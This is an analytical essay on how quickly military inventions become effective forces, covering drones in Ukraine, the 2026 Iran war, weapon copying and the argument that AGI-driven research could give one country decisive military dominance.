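Drone makers responded with image guidance and fibre-optic cable. The defence researchers Horowitz and Kahn write in *La “democratización” de las armas de bajo costo* that a drone on a cable can fly about 20 km. A net can still catch it, so both armies have hung netting over roads and vehicles, and pilots look for holes. For longer distances, Ukraine builds drones that compare their camera images with stored satellite pictures. Scharre says these can fly up to 600 miles without GPS.

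The main difference between the drones and Excalibur may be how quickly their makers can update them. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, so it can tolerate losing most of them and can change the design every few weeks. This has helped it hold off a much larger country. But constant drone surveillance also makes it dangerous for either army to gather a large force, so drones have done more to stop breakthroughs than to produce them. Drones also still depend on older weapons. According to reports from the front, they work better when artillery has first disrupted the enemy's jammers and air defences.

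### Copies and cheap substitutes

The American lead was unusually long. Scharre cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. The United States had precision weapons in quantity for about two decades before any likely opponent could threaten its forces with similar ones.

China was the most important imitator. After 1991 it studied how the United States had built up forces near Iraq for five months without interference, and it bought and built missiles that could prevent a similar buildup in the western Pacific. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles. Some can reach the American bases on Okinawa and Guam, and others are designed to hit aircraft carriers. China has its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, so the United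 States can't simply switch off the missiles' guidance.

Nobody knows how well the anti-ship missiles would work in a war. A carrier can move 10 km or more while a missile is in flight, so China would have to find the ship, track it and pass its position to the missile while the Americans jammed Chinese radars and attacked Chinese satellites. An airbase is a much easier target because it doesn't move.

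Iran couldn't afford an arsenal like China's, so it concentrated on cheap weapons. Its Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that flies up to 2,000 km and explodes on its target. Horowitz and Kahn put its price at $20,000–50,000, compared with about $2 million for an American Tomahawk cruise missile. The Tomahawk is much faster and carries a far larger warhead, but Iran could fire many more Shaheds. Russia began making its own version during its war against Ukraine. Horowitz and Kahn call this combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass".

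### Iran in 2026

Dougherty argues that when nearly every guided weapon hits its target, the opening salvos of a future war could settle it, unless armies learn to disperse and hide. The US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 was close to a test of this idea. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran chose Khamenei's son to replace him, and its forces kept firing from dispersed positions.

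Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives figures for the 39 days of war up to the ceasefire of 8 April. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and killed seven American service members. Six of them died on 1 March, when a drone hit a command post in Kuwait. The defenders never detected it, according to an Army investigation described in Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026). By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *The Iran conflict exposes the new cost curve of war* points out that American bases around Iraq were largely safe from attack in 2003.

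The defenders shot down most of what Iran fired, but often at great expense. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times Scharre's figure of $35,000 for a Shahed. The Allies had faced a similar but smaller imbalance with the V-1. This comparison is slightly unfair to the defence, because an interceptor that saves a $300 million radar aircraft is good value. The bigger problem was that interceptors were running out. Scharre estimates that by June the United States had used about half of its Patriots and 50–80 per cent of its interceptors for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles at high altitude. Replacing them will take years. Cheaper interceptors exist, including a drone called Merops that costs about $15,000, but the United States had too few of them.

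Whether the United States succeeded in the Iran war depends on which of its stated aims are counted. Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed destroying Iran's air force, navy and missile factories, and severely reducing its ability to launch missiles. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* concluded in October that the war had achieved much of this, with 21 Americans killed by then. But the government had also spoken of changing Iran's regime, which survived. It later spoke of reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, which Iran had closed to much of the world's oil trade.

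*Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said in July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. That looks too strong in hindsight, because a June agreement to end the war had already broken down and the US Navy later got Gulf oil exports moving again for a time. Then attacks on ships reached a record in October, according to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* *Technology, War, and the Limits of Innovation Power in the Middle East* (Danon, 2026) judges that Israel and Iran had each used innovation to win on the battlefield, but that neither had won the war.

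Iran is not a peer of the United States, so this is stronger evidence against the idea that precision weapons win wars than a stalemate with China would be. But the United States was unwilling to send an army, so it's weaker evidence about what these weapons could do for a government that was willing. On 3 December President Donald Trump praised an American blockade that had turned back 163 ships. The same day, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported Iran's claim that another tanker had caught fire after hitting a naval mine, the kind of weapon that sank *Audacious* in 1914.

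## How long does an invention take to become a military force?

American engineers first tested a laser-guided bomb in 1965, but guided weapons were still a small share of those coalition aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War. Such delays give enemies time to prepare, and sometimes the war ends before the weapon is in wide use. The delay varies widely. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first atomic test, while GPS satellite navigation took about 12 years to reach a battlefield.

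### Eight weapons compared

The table below gives three dates for each weapon. The first is the demonstration, which is the first test in which the device did its essential job. The second is the first combat use, which means any use against an enemy, even by a single crew. The third is when the weapon first appeared in large enough numbers to make a clear difference to a campaign, whether or not its owner won. The intervals in brackets are measured from the demonstration, so those in the last column are lead times.

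| Weapon | Demonstration | First combat use | Affected a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | January 1916 | September 1916 (8 months) | August 1918, Amiens (2 years 7 months) |
| British radar | February 1935 | late 1939 (nearly 5 years) | August 1940, Battle of Britain (5 years 6 months) |
| Proximity fuze | January 1942 | January 1943 (1 year) | August 1944, defence against the V-1 (2 years 7 months) |
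| V-2 | October 1942 | September 1944 (1 year 11 months) | never |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 (3 weeks) | August 1945 (3 weeks) |
| Laser-guided bomb | April 1965 | 1968 (about 3 years) | May 1972, North Vietnam (7 years 1 month) |
| GPS | December 1978 | January 1991 (12 years) | February 1991, Kuwait and Iraq (12 years) |
| Ukraine's small attack drones | 2022 | 2022 (a few months at most) | late 2023 (more than a year) |

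Some of these dates are debatable. Using Cambrai as the end point for the tank would cut its lead time to 22 months, but the Germans retook most of the ground they lost there within days. The British radar test of February 1935 detected a bomber but didn't measure its distance. GPS helped coalition troops find their way across the desert in 1991, but satellite-guided bombs didn't appear in combat until 1999. Hobbyists had been racing small drones by video link for years before Ukrainians attached explosives to them.

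The three weeks between the atomic bomb's first test and its use are the most misleading figure, because most of the work came before the test. The bomb took three years and ten months from October 1941, when Roosevelt approved a faster programme. A weapon that must be finished before it can be tested is demonstrated near the end of its development, whereas radar was demonstrated near the beginning.

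### What urgency can speed up

War mostly shortened the steps that depended on money and permission. Britain ordered its first 100 tanks in February 1916, within weeks of the first trials. The US Navy took a similar risk with the proximity fuze, and so did the Manhattan Project with its factories.

These programmes saved time by doing several steps at once and accepting waste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon needs three years of development and its factory takes two years to build. Finishing the design first means waiting five years. Building the factory during development cuts this to three, provided the final design suits the machinery. If engineers then spend a year rebuilding the production line, the total is four years, which is still faster. Rework used up much of the time Germany had hoped to save on the Type XXI submarine.

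Urgency helped less with testing. Germany could fire more V-2s in 1944 than it could have in peacetime, but it still had to find out why they were breaking up. Urgency also couldn't fix Germany's shortage of nickel for jet engines.

The supply of skilled workers is another limit. A government at war can recruit more trainees, but they take time to become good at their jobs. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), American shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity, and the most demanding jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years' experience. In the Second World War the United States got around this partly by simplifying the work so that people from civilian factories could do it. Work on a nuclear submarine is much harder to simplify in this way.

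Doctrine and command can improve quickly in war because commanders soon find out what doesn't work. The British needed almost two years of fighting with tanks to reach the methods they used at Amiens, while the Germans were learning how to stop tanks. Britain was lucky to have several peacetime years to connect its radar stations to telephones, filter rooms and fighter squadrons. If the first radar test had been in 1939, urgency would have shortened that work, but probably not to a year.

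Urgency can shorten some steps far more than others. The GPS satellites took more than a decade to put in place, partly because the *Challenger* disaster of 1986 interrupted launches. Most of that work was done when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Urgency then greatly shortened the last step, as the American armed forces bought thousands of commercial receivers within months and taught soldiers to use them.

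### Twelve years, or a few weeks

Major American weapon programmes now take about as long as GPS did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the most expensive ones every year, and in July its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average at just over 12 years from a programme's start to its initial capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not were expected to take about 12.4. The real average is probably longer, because GAO's figure leaves out six programmes that had yet to set a new date, most of them after long delays.

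The causes include technology that wasn't ready, faulty software and poor test results. Programmes also fix their requirements years in advance, so what they deliver may already be obsolete. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for the GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. In a separate report, GAO describes three attempts over eight years to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, none of which has produced one ready for operational use.

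The Pentagon has a faster route that aims to finish within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production in under five years. GAO recommends developing immature technology separately, before a fast programme begins. This is sensible advice for getting equipment to soldiers quickly, but some of the time saved during the programme would be spent before its official start. The advice would help less with a completely new invention.

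Ukraine's drone makers can change a design every few weeks, and software changes reportedly take only days. Speed matters because countermeasures also arrive quickly. Excalibur's hit rate collapsed within six weeks of its first use in Ukraine, which is about a hundredth of the length of a 12-year programme.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Pentagon. Fitting a new radio or camera to an existing drone is a much smaller job than developing a new aircraft, and Ukraine could buy motors, batteries and cameras that civilian factories, many of them in China, already made in huge numbers. Ukraine can also test a drone by sending it at the enemy, whereas a piloted fighter has to be far more reliable from the start. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure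 is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. But many American programmes have no pilot to protect, and GAO's complaints about unfinished technology and rigid requirements apply to those too.

### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

A country also has to be able to use what it builds. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that how an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to buy or develop and how much organisational change it takes to use, such as new kinds of recruiting, training and operations. A military's adoption capacity is its ability to raise the money and make the changes. Mitre relied on this book when he told the Senate that adoption mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

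Expensive inventions don't always require the most reorganisation. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but in Horowitz's account a state can benefit from even a crude bomb without reorganising much. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires an established terrorist group to change a great deal. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz expects older and more successful organisations to find such changes harder, because they have settled routines and more people who can block a new idea.

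Aircraft carriers are demanding in both ways. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in September 1918. Japan and the United States had carriers within a few years, so the ship itself spread fairly easily among the rich naval powers. Military Strategy Magazine notes that all three navies had similar opportunities in aviation between the wars but used them differently.

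British crews in the 1920s usually moved each aircraft below deck before the next one landed. On the American carrier *Langley*, Captain Joseph Reeves had crews push landed aircraft to the front of the deck and put up a barrier to protect them from the next arrival. This was much faster and let the ship operate roughly three times as many aircraft. The method needed a barrier and a lot of practice, but no new ship. Britain was slower to make this sort of change, partly because the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period.

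Japan was the first to mass its carriers, sending six to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It had superb pilots but trained few, and could not replace its losses fast enough. At the battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, Japan still had nine carriers to the Americans' 15. But many of its pilots had only a few months' training, and on the main day of fighting Japan lost about ten times as many aircraft as the United States. American carrier doctrine had been uncertain when the war began but improved through combat, and American schools trained enough pilots for the new carriers.

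After the war several countries bought carriers, often second-hand British ones, but few could fight with them as the Americans did. *The Diffusion of Military Power* treats the spread of carriers and the spread of carrier warfare as separate events. Instead of adopting carrier warfare, most countries relied on an alliance with the United States, gave up competing at sea, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten its carriers. A country can therefore keep a monopoly on a weapon because its rivals lack the capacity to adopt it, but those rivals can still make the weapon less useful by finding ways to counter it.

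The theory fits carriers well, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. Cost is fairly easy to estimate in advance, but organisational capacity is harder, although Horowitz suggests looking at an organisation's age, how much it experiments, and how narrowly it defines its main task. The last criterion implies that a navy that thinks its job is to win battles with big guns should adapt worse than one that thinks its job is to control the sea. But Japan's navy planned for a great gun battle and still led the world in using carriers in 1941.

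### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue that countries behind in technology had an advantage in 1906, because they could copy what worked without repeating the mistakes, but that they no longer do. Many scholars assume the advantage still exists. Germany matched *Dreadnought* in three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017, but the plane was still inferior to the American F-22 in 2018. Copying had saved China little time, since the F-22 had taken about 20 years.

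The two comparisons are meant to be a hard test for the argument, because China had advantages that Germany lacked. Its economy and military budget grew much faster. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth aircraft. Western engine makers also set up businesses in China.

Gilli and Gilli blame complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The tolerances are also tiny. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

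To copy an advanced weapon, a country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, machines and skilled workers to make use of a stolen design. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to produce them.

The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and can't fully write down. Even the owner of a design can lose this knowledge. The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Gilli and Gilli thought that machine learning would not replace tacit knowledge, but they were writing in 2019, well before today's AI systems.

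Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, objects in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the dreadnought and stealth aircraft are too different for a comparison between them to show that copying weapons has become harder over time. *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern equivalent of the dreadnought, and China has mastered those more successfully than stealth. A wide range of industrial countries can build many other important weapons, including cruise and ballistic missiles.

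Farley also thinks the argument neglects export controls and the arms trade. In the early 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines it needed for its submarine propellers. American officials later blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although some of the improvement had begun earlier. Export controls had therefore been part of what looked like a technological barrier.

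The claim that copying saved little time also depends on what China's progress is compared with. In the late 1990s China's own experience was mostly with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so without foreign examples it would presumably have needed much longer than 20 years to produce anything like the J-20. Gilli and Gilli also say that China saved only 14 to 20 per cent on price, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

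Later events have weakened their case further. China now builds the J-20 in large numbers with Chinese engines. They had also mentioned the J-15, a carrier fighter limited to half its fuel or four missiles when taking off from a ramp, but in November 2025 China commissioned a carrier with catapults, which can launch heavier aircraft. Still, these advances took the country with the world's largest manufacturing industry more than two decades, and very few others could have made them.

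Complex weapons take longer to develop as well as to copy. A small drone can reach the front in months, but the enemy can copy it almost as fast. The F-22, a far more complex weapon, had no foreign equal for more than a decade after it entered service in 2005. It first saw combat in September 2014, when it bombed Islamic State, a group with no air force, in Syria.

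## How does AI that invents differ from a single weapon?

Radar, the V-2 and the stealth fighter each gave their owner one new ability, so the enemy had one thing to counter or copy. AGI might be different because it could produce inventions itself, in many fields at once. The argument that this would let one country dominate the others goes roughly like this:

1. AGI takes over AI research. AI then improves faster, and within a few years it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research.
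2. Huge numbers of these AI researchers speed up work in many other fields, including those that matter for weapons.
3. The country that gets there first makes years of progress before its rival has a similar AI, so a small lead in AI becomes a large lead in weapons.
4. The rival might find a countermeasure to any one new weapon, but it can't keep up with a stream of them.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and points out that the doctrine's supporters also assume the owner could keep a superintelligence under control, which other experts doubt.

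### Three versions of the argument

The best-known version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects automated researchers to speed up progress in AI algorithms about tenfold. Superintelligent AI and robots would then fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the military effect with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition was 20–30 years ahead in military technology. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or possibly even months, could be just as decisive.

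The Gulf War is a poor guide to a war between great powers, since better technology was only one reason Iraq lost so badly. But Aschenbrenner is right that nobody should expect a close fight between two countries whose technology is 20 years apart. Great powers have rarely, if ever, been that far apart, so his argument depends on whether AI could create such a gap.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper lists several possible "superweapons". Some would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others would overturn it, such as sensors that reveal every submarine. Each is a familiar kind of wonder weapon, so the usual doubts about countermeasures and copying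 apply.

Hendrycks and his co-authors make a more original claim, that superintelligence would be "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They compare a country that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Cortés also depended on local allies and smallpox, so his victory is weaker evidence that a technological lead would be enough. They don't recommend trying for such a monopoly, partly because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

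Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI are more cautious. They ask the reader to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, but they explicitly avoid predicting when or whether this will happen. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. In this scenario, before the last of them first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years past the point it would otherwise have reached by the time that submarine retired. Pruet and colleagues write that armed forces have nothing to prepare them for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

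Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, if AI can replace human researchers. These four sources do not amount to four independent estimates. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speedup, and Hendrycks and colleagues choose it as a modest-sounding example. Aschenbrenner gives reasons for it, but his most detailed ones concern AI algorithms, which may be much easier to improve quickly than submarines.

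### Multiplying a small lead

A country whose research runs at ten times the normal speed for six months makes five years of ordinary progress. Its rival makes six months of progress in that time, so if the two started level, the gap is four and a half years. The table shows the gap when the rival gets its own AGI, for other leads and speeds.

| Lead in AI | Gap at 2 times normal speed | Gap at 5 times | Gap at 10 times |
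|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years 6 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 8 years | 18 years |

At ten times normal speed, a three-year lead produces a gap of 27 years, which is in the range Aschenbrenner gives for the Gulf War. At twice normal speed, the gap is only three years, which is roughly the usual gap between opponents in land wars since the 1950s. The speed therefore matters as much as the lead, and people know much less about it.

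A "year of ordinary progress" is also a vague unit, because militaries change faster in war than in peace. After four years of wartime change, the armies of 1918 could easily have beaten those of 1914. In peacetime, the Pentagon usually needs more than ten years to finish one major weapon.

Once the rival has its own AGI, its research accelerates too. Suppose it follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. The gap then depends on whether research keeps getting faster:

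| Time since the leader's AGI | Speed stays at 10 times normal | Speed starts at 10 and doubles every 6 months | Speed starts at 10 and halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 12 months | 4.5 years | 9.5 years | 2 years |
| 18 months | 4.5 years | 19.5 years | 9 months |

After AI takes over AI research, the gap grows in the middle column but not in the other two, whereas Amadori and colleagues report the belief that it could only grow. Even in the middle column, the rival is never more than six months behind in calendar time. If the leader can't use its new weapons within those six months, the rival will have them too, though by then the leader may have better ones.

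The leader's advantage could also depend on how the rival gets its AI and how many chips it has. If the leader's AI advances technology at ten times the normal speed, a rival that steals it after two months would be only a year and a half behind. But a rival with fewer chips might reach only five times the normal speed, and would then fall behind by another five years of normal progress every year. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times as much computing power for AI would make discoveries decisively faster.

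*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid or sudden jump in military capability, and that if the gains came gradually, other countries could build their own systems and keep rough parity. This is probably right, but a gradual rise doesn't by itself keep the gap small. If both countries' research slowly accelerates to ten times normal speed, with the rival always six months behind, the gap still grows to four and a half years of research at normal speed. A gradual rise helps the rival mainly by giving it more time to notice what is happening, spend more, steal the leader's work or interfere with it.

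### Can an enemy counter a stream of weapons?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs six months to find a countermeasure to each new weapon. If its enemy introduces a weapon every two years, the country faces an uncountered weapon a quarter of the time. If its enemy introduces one every month, the country always faces about six. It may also have to split its engineers among all six problems, so each takes longer to solve.

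This is a good reason to think AGI could be different from earlier wonder weapons. The proximity fuze and the V-2 each had to succeed on its own, whereas an AI that invents weapons could still give its owner an advantage if many of them failed. But this reasoning depends on only one side having the AI. If the other country's own AI cuts the time for each countermeasure to two weeks, the average number of uncountered weapons falls from six to about 0.5.

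Some countermeasures also work against many weapons at once. New missiles, drones and shells all have to find their targets, so Biddle's methods of hiding and dispersing help against each of them. An AI that made better sensors would therefore be more dangerous than one that made better explosives, so sensing was a reasonable example for Pruet and colleagues to choose.

Allied scientists produced a stream of inventions between 1940 and 1945, and Germany never fully countered it. This supports the claim that a stream of inventions is harder to counter than a single device, but the inventions never put the Allies decades ahead.

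### Thinking faster and testing faster

Much of the time in research goes to building and testing. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, with five years of design and analysis and five of building and testing. If AI does the design and analysis ten times as fast, the total falls to five and a half years. Even if design and analysis took no time, the weapon would still take five years. To develop it ten times as fast, a country would also have to cut the building and testing from five years to one or less.

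Better thinking could reduce testing. An AI with good simulations might have needed far fewer test launches to fix the V-2. Sometimes the data already exist, as they did for Blackett's study of convoy size. An AGI that did this kind of analysis for every weapon in an arsenal could be very useful before it invented anything.

AI research has physical limits too, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human speed, which together could do as much thinking as a million people, but their example is only a tenfold speedup. Aschenbrenner also accepts that a million times more researchers would not make progress a million times faster. He expects AI to get more out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, predicting results from small experiments and skipping useless ones.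 Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that doing this well could save two-thirds to nine-tenths of the computing power on most projects.

The strongest objection Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but most of the important progress comes from perhaps a thousand people inside companies. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that many of them were working on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies had already learned. Both explanations could easily be true, and a country with plenty of AI researchers but few chips might end up in the same position as the academics.

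Outside computing, Aschenbrenner expects robots and physical testing to cause at most a few years' delay. A delay of that length would matter, because the lead he has in mind is one to three years. During the delay, the leader's AIs would think very fast but its laboratories would run at closer to normal speed, so its lead in hardware would grow slowly.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Governments keep results from submarine trials and warhead tests out of the public text that companies use to train their models. A government can give an AI its own secret data, but it can't easily supply the enemy's, and it can't supply know-how that its engineers have never written down.

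Secrecy may be weaker protection for facts about nature or mathematics, because a clever enough outsider can work them out. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered it and kept it private for years, until outside researchers published the same idea. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could similarly expose other technical secrets without spies or stolen blueprints. A rival's AI could also uncover the leader's secrets, which would shorten the leader's advantage.

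### Will ideas run out?

Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each advance usually takes more work than the last. Aschenbrenner accepts this but thinks AI progress would still speed up. On the trend he uses, AI algorithms become about 100 times as efficient every four years. He guesses that the research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold over a four-year period. If a 100-fold improvement lets a company run 100 times as many AI researchers, and the next 100-fold improvement takes only ten times as many, the process can keep itself going.

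This calculation leaves out computing power. By his own figures, the computing power used to train the largest models also grows about 100-fold in four years, and researchers probably found some of the better algorithms by running more experiments. They would have to do without most of that growth in a burst of progress lasting a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, makes a similar distinction. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Automated researchers could use up the good ideas faster than they improved themselves, so fully automating AI research might not be enough for this, although the paper notes that people often assume it is.

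*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses one number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare how strongly better AI helps to build the next AI with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is 0.8, an improvement of 10 points on some scale leads to 8 more in the next cycle of development, then 6.4, and the gains eventually add up to about 50. If the number is 1.1, the 10 points lead to 11 more, then 12.1, and the gains keep growing as long as the number stays above 1.

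Nobody can read this number off a chart of AI progress. The model implies that AI could pass the threshold before any acceleration became visible, and that progress could be rapid even if AI had not passed it, for example because companies were buying more chips.

Two of the nine economists work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note on their paper, METR (2026) lists reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. The two don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much faster the search for better algorithms would go with more capable AI, and they describe their numerical estimates as very loose.

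### What AI has done for research so far

The best evidence comes from software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff used early chatbots to write short pieces of code from 2023, and that by 2025–26 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. By the company's count, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026.

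Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In September the company still reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are consistent, because if 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster.

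They also fit the slower of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, in which AI speeds up work 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, at least 3 times in 2027–28 and at least 10 times in 2028–29. But a modest speedup now is weak evidence that a tenfold one will follow.

Researchers at OpenAI are also using AI much more. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Spending measures use, and a researcher could spend $600 a day on ideas that fail.

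METR ran a more direct test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements, which together made the training 33 times as fast, or about 4 per cent faster per improvement. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports METR's rough estimate that people needed 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models a heavily optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already made the easy improvements, and newer models might do better.

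Many people who work with AI agents think the agents are mostly picking low-hanging fruit. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can only reach the low branches will fill baskets quickly on the first day, then run out of apples it can reach. Whether AI can also make the harder discoveries matters a great deal for an argument about weapons, and its early output is a poor guide to that.

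A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, just as it can run a program, without waiting for a laboratory. Pruet and colleagues note that recent AI progress has been greatest on problems with clear right and wrong answers. The military fields with the most to gain early on are therefore probably codebreaking, cyber attack and defence, and the software in drones and sensors. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyber capability, which fits this pattern. A country could get far ahead in these fields while its ships and missiles improved at close to the usual rate.

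There is much less evidence about physical engineering. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and wide disagreement among experts. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that AI could even slow science down if good predictions from wrong theories led researchers to keep using those theories longer.

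Undersea sensing, for example, depends on materials. Superconductors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance from a submarine's metal hull, but only when they are very cold. One that worked at higher temperatures would be much more practical at sea. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that AI was beginning to show promise in the search for such materials but had produced no confirmed breakthroughs. If AI finds one, a navy will still have to manufacture it, build it into sensors and spread those sensors across an ocean.

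## Could rapid invention alone defeat a great power?

AGI might design weapons much faster than people, but its owner would still have to build them, teach an army to use them and fight an enemy that was adapting. The United States, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so a country trying to conquer one of them would first need a way to avoid nuclear retaliation.

### What instant design would save

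Faster design doesn't shorten the time that testing, factories and training take. If design takes three of the ten years from an idea to a trained force, an AI that did it instantly would still leave seven years of work, so the whole programme would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

AI could speed up the other steps too. The table's split of the remaining seven years is invented but plausible.

| Step | Without AI | Instant design | Other steps also twice as fast | Other steps also five times as fast |
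|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing and fixing | 3 years | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Factories and production | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 0.5 years |
| Training and doctrine | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 0.75 years | 0.3 years |
| Total | 10 years | 7 years | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |

To finish in one year, the other steps would have to go seven times as fast. One slow step can prevent this. If testing went only twice as fast while factories and training went five times as fast, the total would be 2.3 years, most of it spent on testing.

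Faster testing would require simulations that engineers trusted more than a test range, or enough workshops to build and test many prototypes at once. Faster production would require materials already in stock, and robots and machine tools that could switch to products nobody had thought of when the factory was built. All of this is possible, but a country would have to build much of it before the AI was ready.

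People would also have to agree on what to do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. Officials and managers with different goals and knowledge would still face thousands of small decisions about factories, and the armed forces, similarly divided, would face thousands more about how to use the drones. Fearon thinks the biggest military gains may go to whoever uses AGI to make their defence industry radically more efficient, and that this depends more on government and society than on the AGI.

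In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) similarly argues that the American problem in military AI is institutional, not technological. Cheap drones need no special technology, yet in 2026 the US Army was acquiring only 50,000, while Ukraine was making about four million a year. The comparison is a bit harsh, because Ukraine is fighting for survival. But a government that thought it had a short lead in AGI might also act as if it were at war.

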